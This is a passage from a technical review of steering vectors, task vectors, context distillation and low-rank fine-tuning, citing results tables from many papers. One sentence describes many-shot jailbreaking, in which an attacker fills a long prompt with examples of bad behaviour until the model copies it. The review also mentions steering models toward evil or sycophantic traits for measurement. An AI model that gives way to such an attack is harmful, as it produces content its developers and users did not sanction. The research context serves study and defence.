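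Later work found tasks on which this fails. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a task vector acts like a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the prompt's examples. In a transformer with linear attention, a single example allows the model to estimate only a rank-one map from inputs to answers, and such a map usually cannot swap two things. If W = uaᵀ turns x into y and y into x, then both are multiples of u, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1, which means that x and y are either identical or exact opposites.

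Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B with ten-example prompts that mixed tasks with their inverses, as in "a → A, B → b".

| Task | Prompt with examples | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% | 91% |
| Upper case to lower case | 100% | 99% |
| Both, mixed | 100% | 55% |
| English to Spanish | 92% | 88% |
| Spanish to English | 89% | 75% |
| Both, mixed | 64% | 43% |

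On the mixed letter task, the vector usually produced the right letter, but often in the wrong case. The prompt also did much worse on mixed translation, so that drop is not entirely due to the vector. The rank-one argument holds strictly only for linear attention. In a real transformer, a single vector could in principle make the non-linear layers switch the case of any letter. Vectors taken from the last arrow failed at this in the experiment, but a vector trained to do it might succeed.

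On a wider set of tasks, a task vector raised Llama-13B's accuracy with no examples in the prompt from 10% to 72%, about the same as with two examples and no vector (73%). How well a vector works depends heavily on the position it is taken from. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that, in prompts with a colon before each answer, effective vectors tend to appear only at the colons. The same researchers could not get function vectors to work on Gemma 3 models without examples in the prompt.

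### A prompt as steering of varying strength

A task vector mainly has to influence the next word or two, whereas an instruction to flatter the user has to shape a whole answer. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) have the model write an answer with the instruction in its prompt, then run the same answer through the model without the instruction. The difference between the two activations at each token is the steering that the prompt performs. Adding these differences to the activations in the second run reproduces the prompt's effect exactly, but only for that answer, so they looked for a simple rule that predicts the differences.

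Ordinary steering would match the prompt if the differences all had the same direction and length. Heyman and Vandeputte found a shared direction plausible for some instructions, but the lengths clearly varied. When a prompt asked Llama-3.2-3B for flattery, the differences were large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn flattering or not, but very small at many other tokens.

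A constant strength therefore can't match a prompt whose effect varies from token to token. Suppose the prompt's effect has strengths 7, 1, 1 and 1 at four successive tokens. The constant with the smallest squared error is 2.5, which is 4.5 too weak at the first token and 1.5 too strong at each of the others. At those three tokens, adding nothing would be closer to the prompt's effect. Raising the constant to 7 would match the first token but make the steering 6 too strong at the other three.

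Their replacement makes the strength depend on the activation:

h′ = h + α ReLU(w · h + b) z.

The direction z is fixed, and w and b are trained to compute from h how strongly to steer along it. Without the ReLU and b, this would be a rank-one weight update. The ReLU prevents the steering from reversing direction. Heyman and Vandeputte applied the rule at one layer or at every layer. They trained it either to match the activations that the prompt produces or to make the prompted answers more likely. Because they filtered out most answers in which the prompt had failed, the replacement could in principle outperform the prompt.

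They first tested three traits: evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and a tendency to make things up. They adjusted the strength of each method until the model's answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then scored from 0 to 100 how clearly the answers showed the trait. All the vectors in this table except the averaged difference were trained to match activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
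|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant strength, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Varying strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength helped considerably when steering at one layer but made little difference when steering at every layer. At the layer where it was added, a constant vector moved the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did, but in later layers it brought them closer. The later layers seem to shift the effect towards the tokens where the prompt would have had it, which may explain the difference. A constant vector can therefore produce the right behaviour without imitating the prompt at the layer where it acts. The varying rule did imitate the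 prompt when applied at every layer. In the sycophancy test on Llama-3.2-3B, it produced activations from layer 10 onwards that were closer to those of the original prompt than the activations from a differently worded prompt for the same trait.

In AxBench, the second test, a model must work a given concept into its answers. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine use of the concept, fluency and relevance to the question. Heyman and Vandeputte used 500 concepts for each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Prompting scored 0.731 on the smaller model and 1.075 on the larger. Steering with varying strength at every layer scored 0.871 and 1.120, and the best LoRA results were 0.793 and 0.631. On the smaller model, steering's gain over prompting came with a noticeable loss of relevance. At a single layer of the larger model, varying the strength had no advantage over keeping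 it constant (0.900 against 0.903).

The replacements were less successful on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow formatting instructions. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed. These vectors were trained to make the prompted answers more likely.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
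| Constant strength, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Constant strength, every layer | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Varying strength, every layer | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

Training to match activations usually gave worse results here. With this training, varying the strength at one layer reached only 29.3% on Phi-3-mini. For several kinds of instruction, the error in the activations barely fell during training. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that a single direction cannot represent what the prompt does in these cases, and they suggest trying several directions at once.

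Part of the shortfall arises because five of the twelve kinds of instruction include a detail that changes from case to case, such as the number of sections to write, and one vector for the whole kind cannot convey it. Without those five, varying the steering strength at every layer beat prompting on three of the four models. According to the ICML summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method replaces single instructions, not the long system prompts that developers use to set up an assistant.

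### Examples and steering on one scale

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare steering with examples instead of instructions. They treat both as ways of changing how strongly a model believes that a concept applies, such as a particular persona. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a belief are the prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues treat examples as evidence and steering as a change to the prior. For N examples and a steering vector of strength m, their equation is

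log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α).

The constant b is the model's initial leaning, and γ and α describe how evidence builds up. When α is between 0 and 1, each example counts for less than the last. The term am follows from assuming that a linear classifier can detect the concept from the activations. Moving the activation along the classifier's direction then raises the log-odds in proportion to the distance moved, whatever the examples were.

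Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the model becomes more likely than not to show the behaviour:

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

With the invented values a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, this equals (4 − m)². The model needs 16 examples without steering, 9 with m = 1, and 25 with m = −1, which steers in the opposite direction.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B with yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. The prompts contained up to 128 questions already answered as the persona would answer them. After fitting the four constants, they predicted the model's average behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98, and the predicted crossover points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97. The equation could help predict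 many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model produces it too.

These correlations are impressive but are weak evidence about belief, because any mechanism in which examples and steering add up in log-odds would fit the smooth, S-shaped curves equally well. The experiment does support the addition itself, which means that a given amount of steering can replace a calculable number of examples. However, the addition broke down at large steering strengths, the theory covers only binary concepts, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. The answers were also a single yes or no, so the experiment could not detect the variation in strength across a long answer that is important in Heyman and Vandeputte's work.

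### When a single vector is unreliable

Steering can also do nothing or backfire on individual questions even when it works on average. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat to find out why some are much easier to steer than others. Each steering vector was an average of many activation differences, and steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), which points in nearly the same direction as both. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average, but both point well away from it.

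Steering also worked better when answers that showed the behaviour were well separated from the others along the vector. Changing the prompts used to compute the vectors changed their directions but not their overall performance, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard with the others. Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The results fit this explanation, but they are correlations from one fairly old model answering two-choice questions.

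Steering at every token can also make the answer worse. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) add a vector to only a few tokens of the user's prompt and do not steer the generated text. They train the vector's strength together with its direction, so the strength needs no tuning afterwards. On AxBench, this method outperformed vectors added throughout the text, and it reduced the model's general abilities less at the same level of resistance to attacks that try to suppress the steered concept.

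The method works mainly by changing the keys and values that later tokens attend to. As with a prefix, the effect on a later token depends on how strongly that token attends to the altered keys and values, so a fixed vector's effect varies between tokens, somewhat as a prompt's does.

### Training a model to do without its prompt

Context distillation trains the weights to reproduce a prompt's effect on the output, whatever happens to the activations. The idea goes back to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021 and Snell and colleagues in 2022. One model plays both teacher and student. The teacher receives a context c and a query x, the student receives only x, and training minimises the average over many queries of

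KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θc(y | x) ).

This quantity measures how far the student's probabilities for an answer y are from the teacher's, and it is zero when they agree. If it were zero for every query, the new weights θ_c would fully replace the context, but training covers only a sample of queries.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much distillation depends on the questions used. The experiments tested Gemma-2-2B on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and compared its scores with those of the same model given the passage in its prompt. Distilling a passage with the test question itself preserved 98.8% of the score. Distilling with 20 other questions, generated automatically, preserved only 50.6%. Using 100 preserved 65.0% and took more than ten minutes per passage.

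Charakorn and colleagues' own method avoids separate training for each passage by using a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The frozen language model reads the document, and the hypernetwork turns the activations at each layer into a rank-8 LoRA update for that layer's MLP output matrix. They trained the hypernetwork on a large collection of documents with the distillation objective above. In the same SQuAD comparison, it preserved 86.6% of the score and took about a tenth of a second. On the main SQuAD test, it preserved 82.5%. They acknowledge that ordinary distillation would probably overtake it with hundreds or thousands of questions per passage, but that would take much longer.

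For long documents, the hypernetwork processes one chunk at a time and combines the updates, so the total rank grows with document length. When the task was to find one number hidden in a long text, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to 40,000 tokens, although Gemma-2-2B's context window holds only about 8,000 and the hypernetwork was trained on texts of at most 256. A newer system, from *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), generates the updates for all layers jointly instead of one layer at a time.

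Charakorn and colleagues suggest safety and alignment prompts as prime candidates for compiling, because these prompts otherwise have to stay in the context all the time. But their experiments mostly test recall of facts, and a prompt that governs behaviour on every topic may be easier or harder to compile.

### What a compiled document loses

Derehag (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, tested the released system as a possible memory for AI assistants. On SQuAD questions about a single passage, Gemma-2-2B's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 0.882 with the text and 0.755 with the compiled update. Of the questions the model got right with the text but wrong with the update, 46% got the answer to another question about the same passage, compared with 10% for the model with no access to the passage. This suggests that the update often contains the right facts but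 doesn't reliably attach them to the right questions.

Derehag used generated questions to train low-rank updates for individual passages. Answers that those questions covered became nearly as accurate as when the model was given the passage, but other answers got worse. Raising the rank from 8 to 64 made no reliable difference in the short training runs tested. The static patches of Mazzawi and colleagues overfitted similarly.

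Part of the loss arises because a model given the document can attend to it again while generating each token of its answer. On a mixed set of questions, F1 was 0.688 with normal access to the document. It fell to 0.444 when only the question tokens could attend to the document, and to 0.427 when only the answer tokens could. With the compiled update, F1 was 0.633, and it rose to 0.658 when the answer tokens could also attend to the document.

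F1 drops much more when the system adds together the updates from several documents. With eight documents, only one of them relevant, F1 was 0.870 with all eight given as text, 0.740 with only the relevant update, and 0.198 with all eight updates. Shrinking each update to compensate for their number raised F1 only to 0.301.

In a single layer of linear attention, adding the contributions of several documents would exactly match the effect of putting them all in the prompt. Softmax attention, however, can give an irrelevant document almost no weight, but a LoRA update acts on every token even when its document is irrelevant. *Latent Merger* (2026) proposes merging the documents' codes inside the hypernetwork before turning them into a single update.

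Derehag also tried the system on PersonaMem-v2, which tests whether a model can infer a user's preferences from past conversations. Qwen3-4B scored 39.1% with the user's long-term memory compiled into one update, 39.0% with the same memory as text, and 37.6% without that memory. The last score was so close to the others because the model also received excerpts from relevant conversations, so the test could hardly have revealed a loss from compiling the memory.

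### The same data in the prompt or in the weights

Distillation trains a model on the answers it gives when it can read a text. Ordinary fine-tuning trains it on the text itself, and the model may then be unable to draw conclusions that it draws easily when the text is in its prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemini 1.5 Flash's use of the same invented facts when they were in its prompt and when it was fine-tuned on them. In one test, the sentences named fictional celebrities and then described them, and the model had to choose the right name for a description. It was almost always right with the sentences in its prompt. After fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, scoring below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names. It tended to choose names that had come after descriptions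 elsewhere in its training data.

In-context learning also did better than fine-tuning on syllogisms, such as concluding that all A are C from "all A are B" and "all B are C". Its lead was smaller on a set of 110 interrelated categories with nonsense names. There, fine-tuning did better than chance even on reversed facts, possibly because the answers could be inferred from other facts in the set. When the only information about a category was which larger group it belonged to, in-context learning had almost no advantage. For the largest data sets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, relying on the documents to repeat many of the same facts, so the comparison is not perfectly even.

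They then gave a model the facts in context, had it rephrase them, reverse them and draw inferences from them, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning now did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrity test, and better on many of the others. The weights could therefore hold the missing conclusions, but training on the original sentences had not put them there, so the failure is not evidence of a limit on fine-tuning. Context distillation has a similar advantage because it also trains on text that the model generates with the source in context.

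Fine-tuning sometimes generalises better than in-context learning. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, using artificial languages, which contain grammatical patterns but no facts. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, up to 1,024 strings from a language. They checked whether the models assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on the language of the examples, except in some models where the two were close. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and succeeded only when the language was similar to the original.

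As models learned a language better, the probabilities they gave to individual strings under in-context learning and under fine-tuning agreed less. A prompted model and a fine-tuned model can therefore both do well on a task while having learned different versions of it. In-context learning improved with model size but fine-tuning did not, so the gap between the two methods on the original language may be smaller in today's much larger models.

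## Experiments that train a steering vector in place of a weight update

Gradient descent can train both steering vectors and weight updates, so they are easier to compare fairly than prompting and fine-tuning, which use the same data in different ways. Researchers keep the data and objective the same and vary only the form of the trainable change, which may be one vector per layer, a rank-one LoRA update, a higher-rank update, or an update to all the weights. If fixed vectors do as well as a rank-one update, the task probably didn't require a change whose strength varies with the input. This assumes that training gets close to the best result each form allows, which depends on settings such as the learning rate.

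Several of these experiments use reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model generates several solutions to each problem, and a program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes each solution more or less likely, in proportion to its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25, so the difference is 0.75 for each correct solution and −0.25 for each incorrect one. Bias-only training uses these differences to update only the steering vectors, whereas full fine-tuning can use them to update every weight in the model.

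### Vectors trained on mathematics

Sinii and colleagues trained one vector at the end of every layer in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the vectors add about 0.0016% more parameters. For comparison, they trained rank-4 LoRA updates and, separately, all the weights. The training problems came from GSM8K or from MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 test problems from the same set, averaged over eight attempts.

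| Model | Problems | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
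| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

They also tested each trained model on the other set of problems, for 16 comparisons in all. In every comparison, the vectors recovered at least 80% of the gain from full fine-tuning. They matched or beat full fine-tuning in six comparisons and fell short by less than two points in two and by 4 to 7 points in the other eight.

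In Sinii and colleagues' results, LoRA usually narrows the remaining gap between steering vectors and full fine-tuning without closing it, although they write that it always bridges the gap. LoRA beat the vectors in all eight comparisons with a large gap, but it caught up with full fine-tuning in only one and stayed 0.7 to 3.1 points behind in the rest. They attribute LoRA's advantage over the vectors to its finer control over what it adds to the residual stream. But a rank-4 update also has many more parameters than a set of vectors, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of an addition that depends on the input.

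Full fine-tuning did worst of the three on MATH with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Because it changes every weight, it can achieve nearly anything that a smaller change can, so this run must have fallen well short of the best possible result. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training fewer parameters helps prevent overfitting, and acknowledge that they tried few training settings. The scores near 1% for two untrained models are a poor measure of mathematical ability, because a solution earned a reward only if it put the answer in a particular box format. Part of the gain probably came from learning to use the box.

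Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues extended the experiment to larger models in *Think small*. They trained the models on a different set of problems and averaged the scores over six mathematics tests. The last column below is calculated from their averages.

| Model | Untrained | Vectors | All weights | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 | 102% |
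| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 100% |

The vectors did about as well as full fine-tuning on every model except the base version of Llama. That model's low starting score alone doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen2.5-1.5B also started low and the vectors did no worse than full fine-tuning on it.

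### How much simpler changes achieve

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) studied what the vectors do by training a vector at a single layer, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and repeating this for each layer of two models. The table also includes untrained models that always choose the most likely token, instead of sampling (picking each token at random according to its probability) as models normally do.

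| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, sampling | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Untrained, most likely token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One vector at layer 9, sampling | 37.6 | 24.7 |
| A vector at every layer, sampling | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights, sampling | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Training started from the models in the first row. For Llama, always choosing the most likely token achieves two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Much of this model's gain from training may therefore have come from more consistently giving the answers it was already most likely to give.

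A vector at the last layer of the Qwen model raised its score to 29.4%. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only make some tokens more likely and others less. It mainly made the model start its solution with "To". When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the end of the prompt and used no vector, the untrained model improved by 10 to 11 points, both when sampling and when choosing the most likely token at each step. With the second method, it therefore scored about 35%, roughly 70% of the way from the first row to the last. For Llama, the corresponding word was "Step", and it had a smaller effect.

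### Whether a vector can only amplify

Sinii and colleagues interpret their first results under the working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the model already has. If this is right, the success of the vectors means that reinforcement learning created no new abilities. Sinii and colleagues do not prove the assumption, and a small example gives reason to doubt it.

Suppose a frozen layer receives the sum s of two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2). The layer computes "and", since the result is 1 only if both inputs are 1. A steering vector that adds 1 to s changes the function to ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which is 1 if at least one input is 1, so the layer now computes "or". If "or" counts as latent in the original weights, then so does everything else a vector can bring about. The assumption that vectors only elicit what is latent would then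 be true by definition, and no experiment with vectors could count against it.

The effect of the word "To" is better evidence of latent ability than the vectors are, because one common word can hardly contain a method for solving mathematics problems. However, the word accounts for only part of the gain.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, rebuilt the difference between base models and reasoning models using a set of vectors, each of which can induce a kind of reasoning in the base model, and a classifier that determines when to add them. This supports the idea that the base model already has the individual skills, but it also suggests that training teaches the model when to use them.

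Ward, Lin and colleagues used a base model's activations to compute a vector for backtracking, in which a model stops and reconsiders, often after writing "Wait". Adding the vector caused backtracking in the reasoning model trained from that base model, but not in the base model itself. The direction was therefore already present in the base model, and training must have changed how later layers respond to it. A vector trained to produce backtracking in the base model, rather than computed from its activations, might still work.

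### A rank-one update for reasoning

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, tested rank-one updates, which are one step more complex than a fixed vector, on a larger model. They used supervised training, not reinforcement learning, to teach Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. One version had a rank-one update to every attention and MLP matrix, with less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, and the other changed all the weights.

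| Test | Untrained | Rank-one LoRA | All weights | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The two trained versions differ by three of the 30 problems on AIME and two of the 198 questions on GPQA-Diamond. The rank-one update clearly recovers most of the gain, but these tests are too small to show whether the true share is closer to 70% or 100%.

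Ward and colleagues recorded the full update's 448 input-dependent strengths aᵀh, one per matrix, as the model reasoned. They then had another language model describe when each was high. About 22% had one clear trigger, such as the word "Wait" or single-letter variables in equations, roughly the same proportion as for ordinary MLP neurons. The MLP updates mattered more than the attention updates. The model did poorly on all three tests without the MLP updates, but still beat the untrained model without the attention updates.

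Ward and colleagues next tried steering with the directions themselves, with inconclusive results. The directions had no noticeable effect until their strength was more than 50 times the normal level, at which point the model tended to backtrack repeatedly. This does not necessarily conflict with the results on bias-only training, because Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors to work as constants, whereas Ward and colleagues extracted directions that had worked as part of a set of 448, each with a strength that changed from token to token. A direction may contribute little without those changes in strength and the other directions. The result is therefore evidence against extracting a vector from a trained update, but a vector trained directly might still have worked.

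### Constant vectors in image generators

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. At each step, a transformer predicts how to change the current noisy image. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve these models at tasks such as drawing legible text. Meral and colleagues found that constant vectors, which don't depend on the prompt, are enough for most of the improvement, even though every prompt asks for different words.

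One study used six image models and two video models that other groups had tuned by reinforcement learning, six with LoRA and two by changing all the weights. For each one, it froze the original model and trained steering vectors to make that model's predictions resemble those of the tuned version. The vectors were the same for every prompt and token, but could differ between early and late steps and between passes with and without the prompt. For the image model SD3.5-M, the vectors had 0.29 million parameters, compared with 18.8 million for the LoRA update. The vectors recovered 90% to 96% of the gain in reward on the image models, and 90% and 112% on the two video models.

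The earlier vectors were fitted to copy a finished model, so Meral and colleagues also trained vectors on SD3.5-M from scratch, using only the reward. These reached 105% of the tuned model's gain on drawing text and 104% of its gain on a score that predicts human preferences. In a study with 25 people, images made with the vectors were about as popular as those from the tuned models.

Several controls help to interpret these numbers:

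- A LoRA update with as many parameters as the vectors, fitted in the same way, did no better in any detectable way on the models they compared, and did worse on one video model.
- Using the average change in activations as the vector recovered only 22% of the gain on drawing text, against 94% for the fitted vectors.
- Keeping only the rank-one part of the trained LoRA update recovered 63% of that gain.
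- When they replaced the trained update with a random one, fitted vectors still removed 33% to 44% of the difference in predictions. For the real updates the figure was 69% to 87%.

The average and the rank-one part both did worse than a fitted constant, which is consistent with the explanation above of why the directions extracted from Qwen failed. The random updates are a useful baseline because a constant can imitate a fair share of almost any change.

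Vectors did less well on models that had learned to draw a new subject by supervised training. Meral and colleagues invented six people, trained a model to draw each one from ten pictures, and fitted vectors to the result. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial similarity, compared with 81% to 91% for a LoRA update of the same size. The vectors reproduced a person's general appearance but not the exact identity.

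This comparison bears on the claim that vectors only amplify what the base model already has. The base model could not have known these people, yet constant vectors recovered most of the measured gain, perhaps because familiar features such as hair and age make up much of a person's similarity score. A high recovery rate is therefore weak evidence that training taught nothing new. Meral and colleagues conclude that supervised training on a new subject needs more than a constant shift, while reinforcement learning does not. But their examples differ in training method and in how new the content is, so either could explain the difference.

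### What carries over to language models

The image experiments show in detail how a constant can have different effects on different prompts. In SD3.5-M, image tokens and text tokens attend to each other, and a vector can shift the text tokens alone. Suppose it adds δ to the key of every text token. For an image token with query q, the odds of attending to text rather than image are then multiplied by

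exp(q · δ / √d_k).

If this factor is 3, a token that gave half its attention to text now gives it 75%. The factor depends on q, so the same vector affects some parts of the image strongly and others weakly. When Meral and colleagues made only the image tokens use the text tokens' original keys and values, the vectors lost 80% to 90% of their effect. The models tuned by reinforcement learning lost about 75% of their gains under the same test, which suggests that the vectors and reinforcement learning work through a similar mechanism.

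This mechanism does not transfer directly to a language model that receives the same vector at every token. If we ignore normalisation and positional encoding, shifting every key by δ adds the same amount, q · δ / √d_k, to all of a query's attention scores, so the softmax cancels it. But shifting the query changes each token's score by an amount that depends on that token's key, so a constant vector can still redirect attention.

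The general lesson carries over to language models, because their later layers are also non-linear and can turn a constant vector into a change that fits the input. The results of Sinii and colleagues suggest that this does happen, at least for mathematics. The high recovery rates may not carry over, because they concern image scores and all eight models had undergone the same broad type of reinforcement learning. Meral and colleagues did not test training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, a common way to align language models.

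### The same objective with different forms

Xu and colleagues compared forms of intervention by their effects on behaviour rather than by their mathematics. They trained a steering vector, a LoRA update or a whole MLP output matrix at one layer of Gemma-2-9B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With all three, the log-odds of the answer with the target trait rose with the strength m and then levelled off, as in the curves described earlier.

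Xu and colleagues fitted these curves with

(αm + β) D(m) + b,

where D(m) is close to 1 for moderate strengths and falls towards zero for large ones. The fit explained more than 95% of the variation in most cases. D(m) has separate constants for positive and negative m, so the formula has nine constants in all and could fit many smooth curves. The similarity between the three forms is more informative than the fit. Their measure of coherence, the chance of giving either of the two matched answers, has a weakness, since it also falls if the model starts giving a perfectly good third answer.

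They also compared the trained interventions by the quality of the answers on AxBench, again scored from 0 to 2. They trained each form with three objectives: ordinary supervised training, the preference objective RePS from Wu and colleagues, and their own objective, SPLIT, which rewards a preference for the trait while keeping both answers likely.

| Objective | Gemma: matrix | Gemma: LoRA | Gemma: vector | Qwen: matrix | Qwen: LoRA | Qwen: vector |
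|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| RePS | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

On Gemma, the training objective affected scores more than the choice between a vector and a matrix. On Qwen, vectors scored highest with every objective, although a matrix has thousands of times as many parameters. Untrained vectors, made by averaging activation differences, scored only about 1.0 on both models. The test covered ten concepts with eight questions each, so small differences in score are unreliable.

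Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, tested how much it helps to vary the strength. They add

(c · h + c₀) d

to the activation after each block. The direction d comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept in the activations, and training sets only c and c₀. This is a rank-one update with a fixed output direction, plus a constant multiple of the same direction. It resembles the rule of Heyman and Vandeputte without the ReLU.

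The experiments compared variable-strength steering with fixed steering, LoRA and ReFT on 11 tasks and four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using rank one for every method. The tasks included translation, step-by-step reasoning and refusing harmful requests. Varying the strength beat fixed steering in nearly every case, and it matched or beat LoRA and ReFT when training data were scarce. Part of fixed steering's deficit may come from its use of a single strength for all blocks. LoRA and ReFT were also at a disadvantage because they learned from ten example answers per task, while the steering methods also had 50 to 200 labelled prompts for finding the direction.

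### What equal scores leave open

Sinii and colleagues tested their models only on mathematics, so their results do not show whether vectors and full fine-tuning change conversation or coding in the same way. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, they also moved vectors between related models. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B improved its instruction-tuned version by 94% as much as vectors trained on that version itself. But vectors trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse at mathematics than it was with no vectors. A vector's effect depends on the weights around it, so further training of the model could weaken or reverse that effect.

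Side effects also need separate tests. Reinforcement learning on human preferences made SD3.5-M's images less colourful and less varied, and the vectors that Meral and colleagues trained to copy the tuned model had almost exactly the same side effects. Colour variation fell to 55% of the original level in the tuned model and 54% with the vectors, and the variety of images for a given prompt fell to 52% in both. Constant vectors can thus reproduce the side effects of tuning as well as its effect on reward. Vectors trained on the reward alone, rather than to copy a tuned model, could have different side effects.

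Vectors trained for the same purpose can work through different internal mechanisms. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors at many layers brought similar gains. Sinii and colleagues found that an early layer's vector, after passing through the network to a later layer, was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained at that later layer. When they trained new vectors at two layers, requiring each to be perpendicular to the original vector at that layer, neither did as well. The last layer's vector worked mainly by changing the first word. The vector one layer earlier worked largely through the final MLP, favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", and hardly changed where the model attended.

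Hsu and colleagues tested whether the directions that LoRA and ReFT learned could also be used to monitor a model, by detecting the concept in new text. These directions steered the model well but were only slightly better than random directions at detection. On several tasks, even a random direction worked for steering when training set its strength at each token.

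## Inspection of fine-tuned models for a single added direction

To test whether ordinary fine-tuning acts like adding a single direction, researchers compare the activations of a fine-tuned model with those of the model it started from. A vector trained from scratch isn't enough to test this, because it only shows what adding a constant vector can achieve, and fine-tuning can change a model in more complicated ways. In several models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, the change at a given layer lies mostly along one direction, and adding that direction to the original model produces much of the new behaviour. There is far less evidence that the broad post-training of commercial models works this way.

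### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

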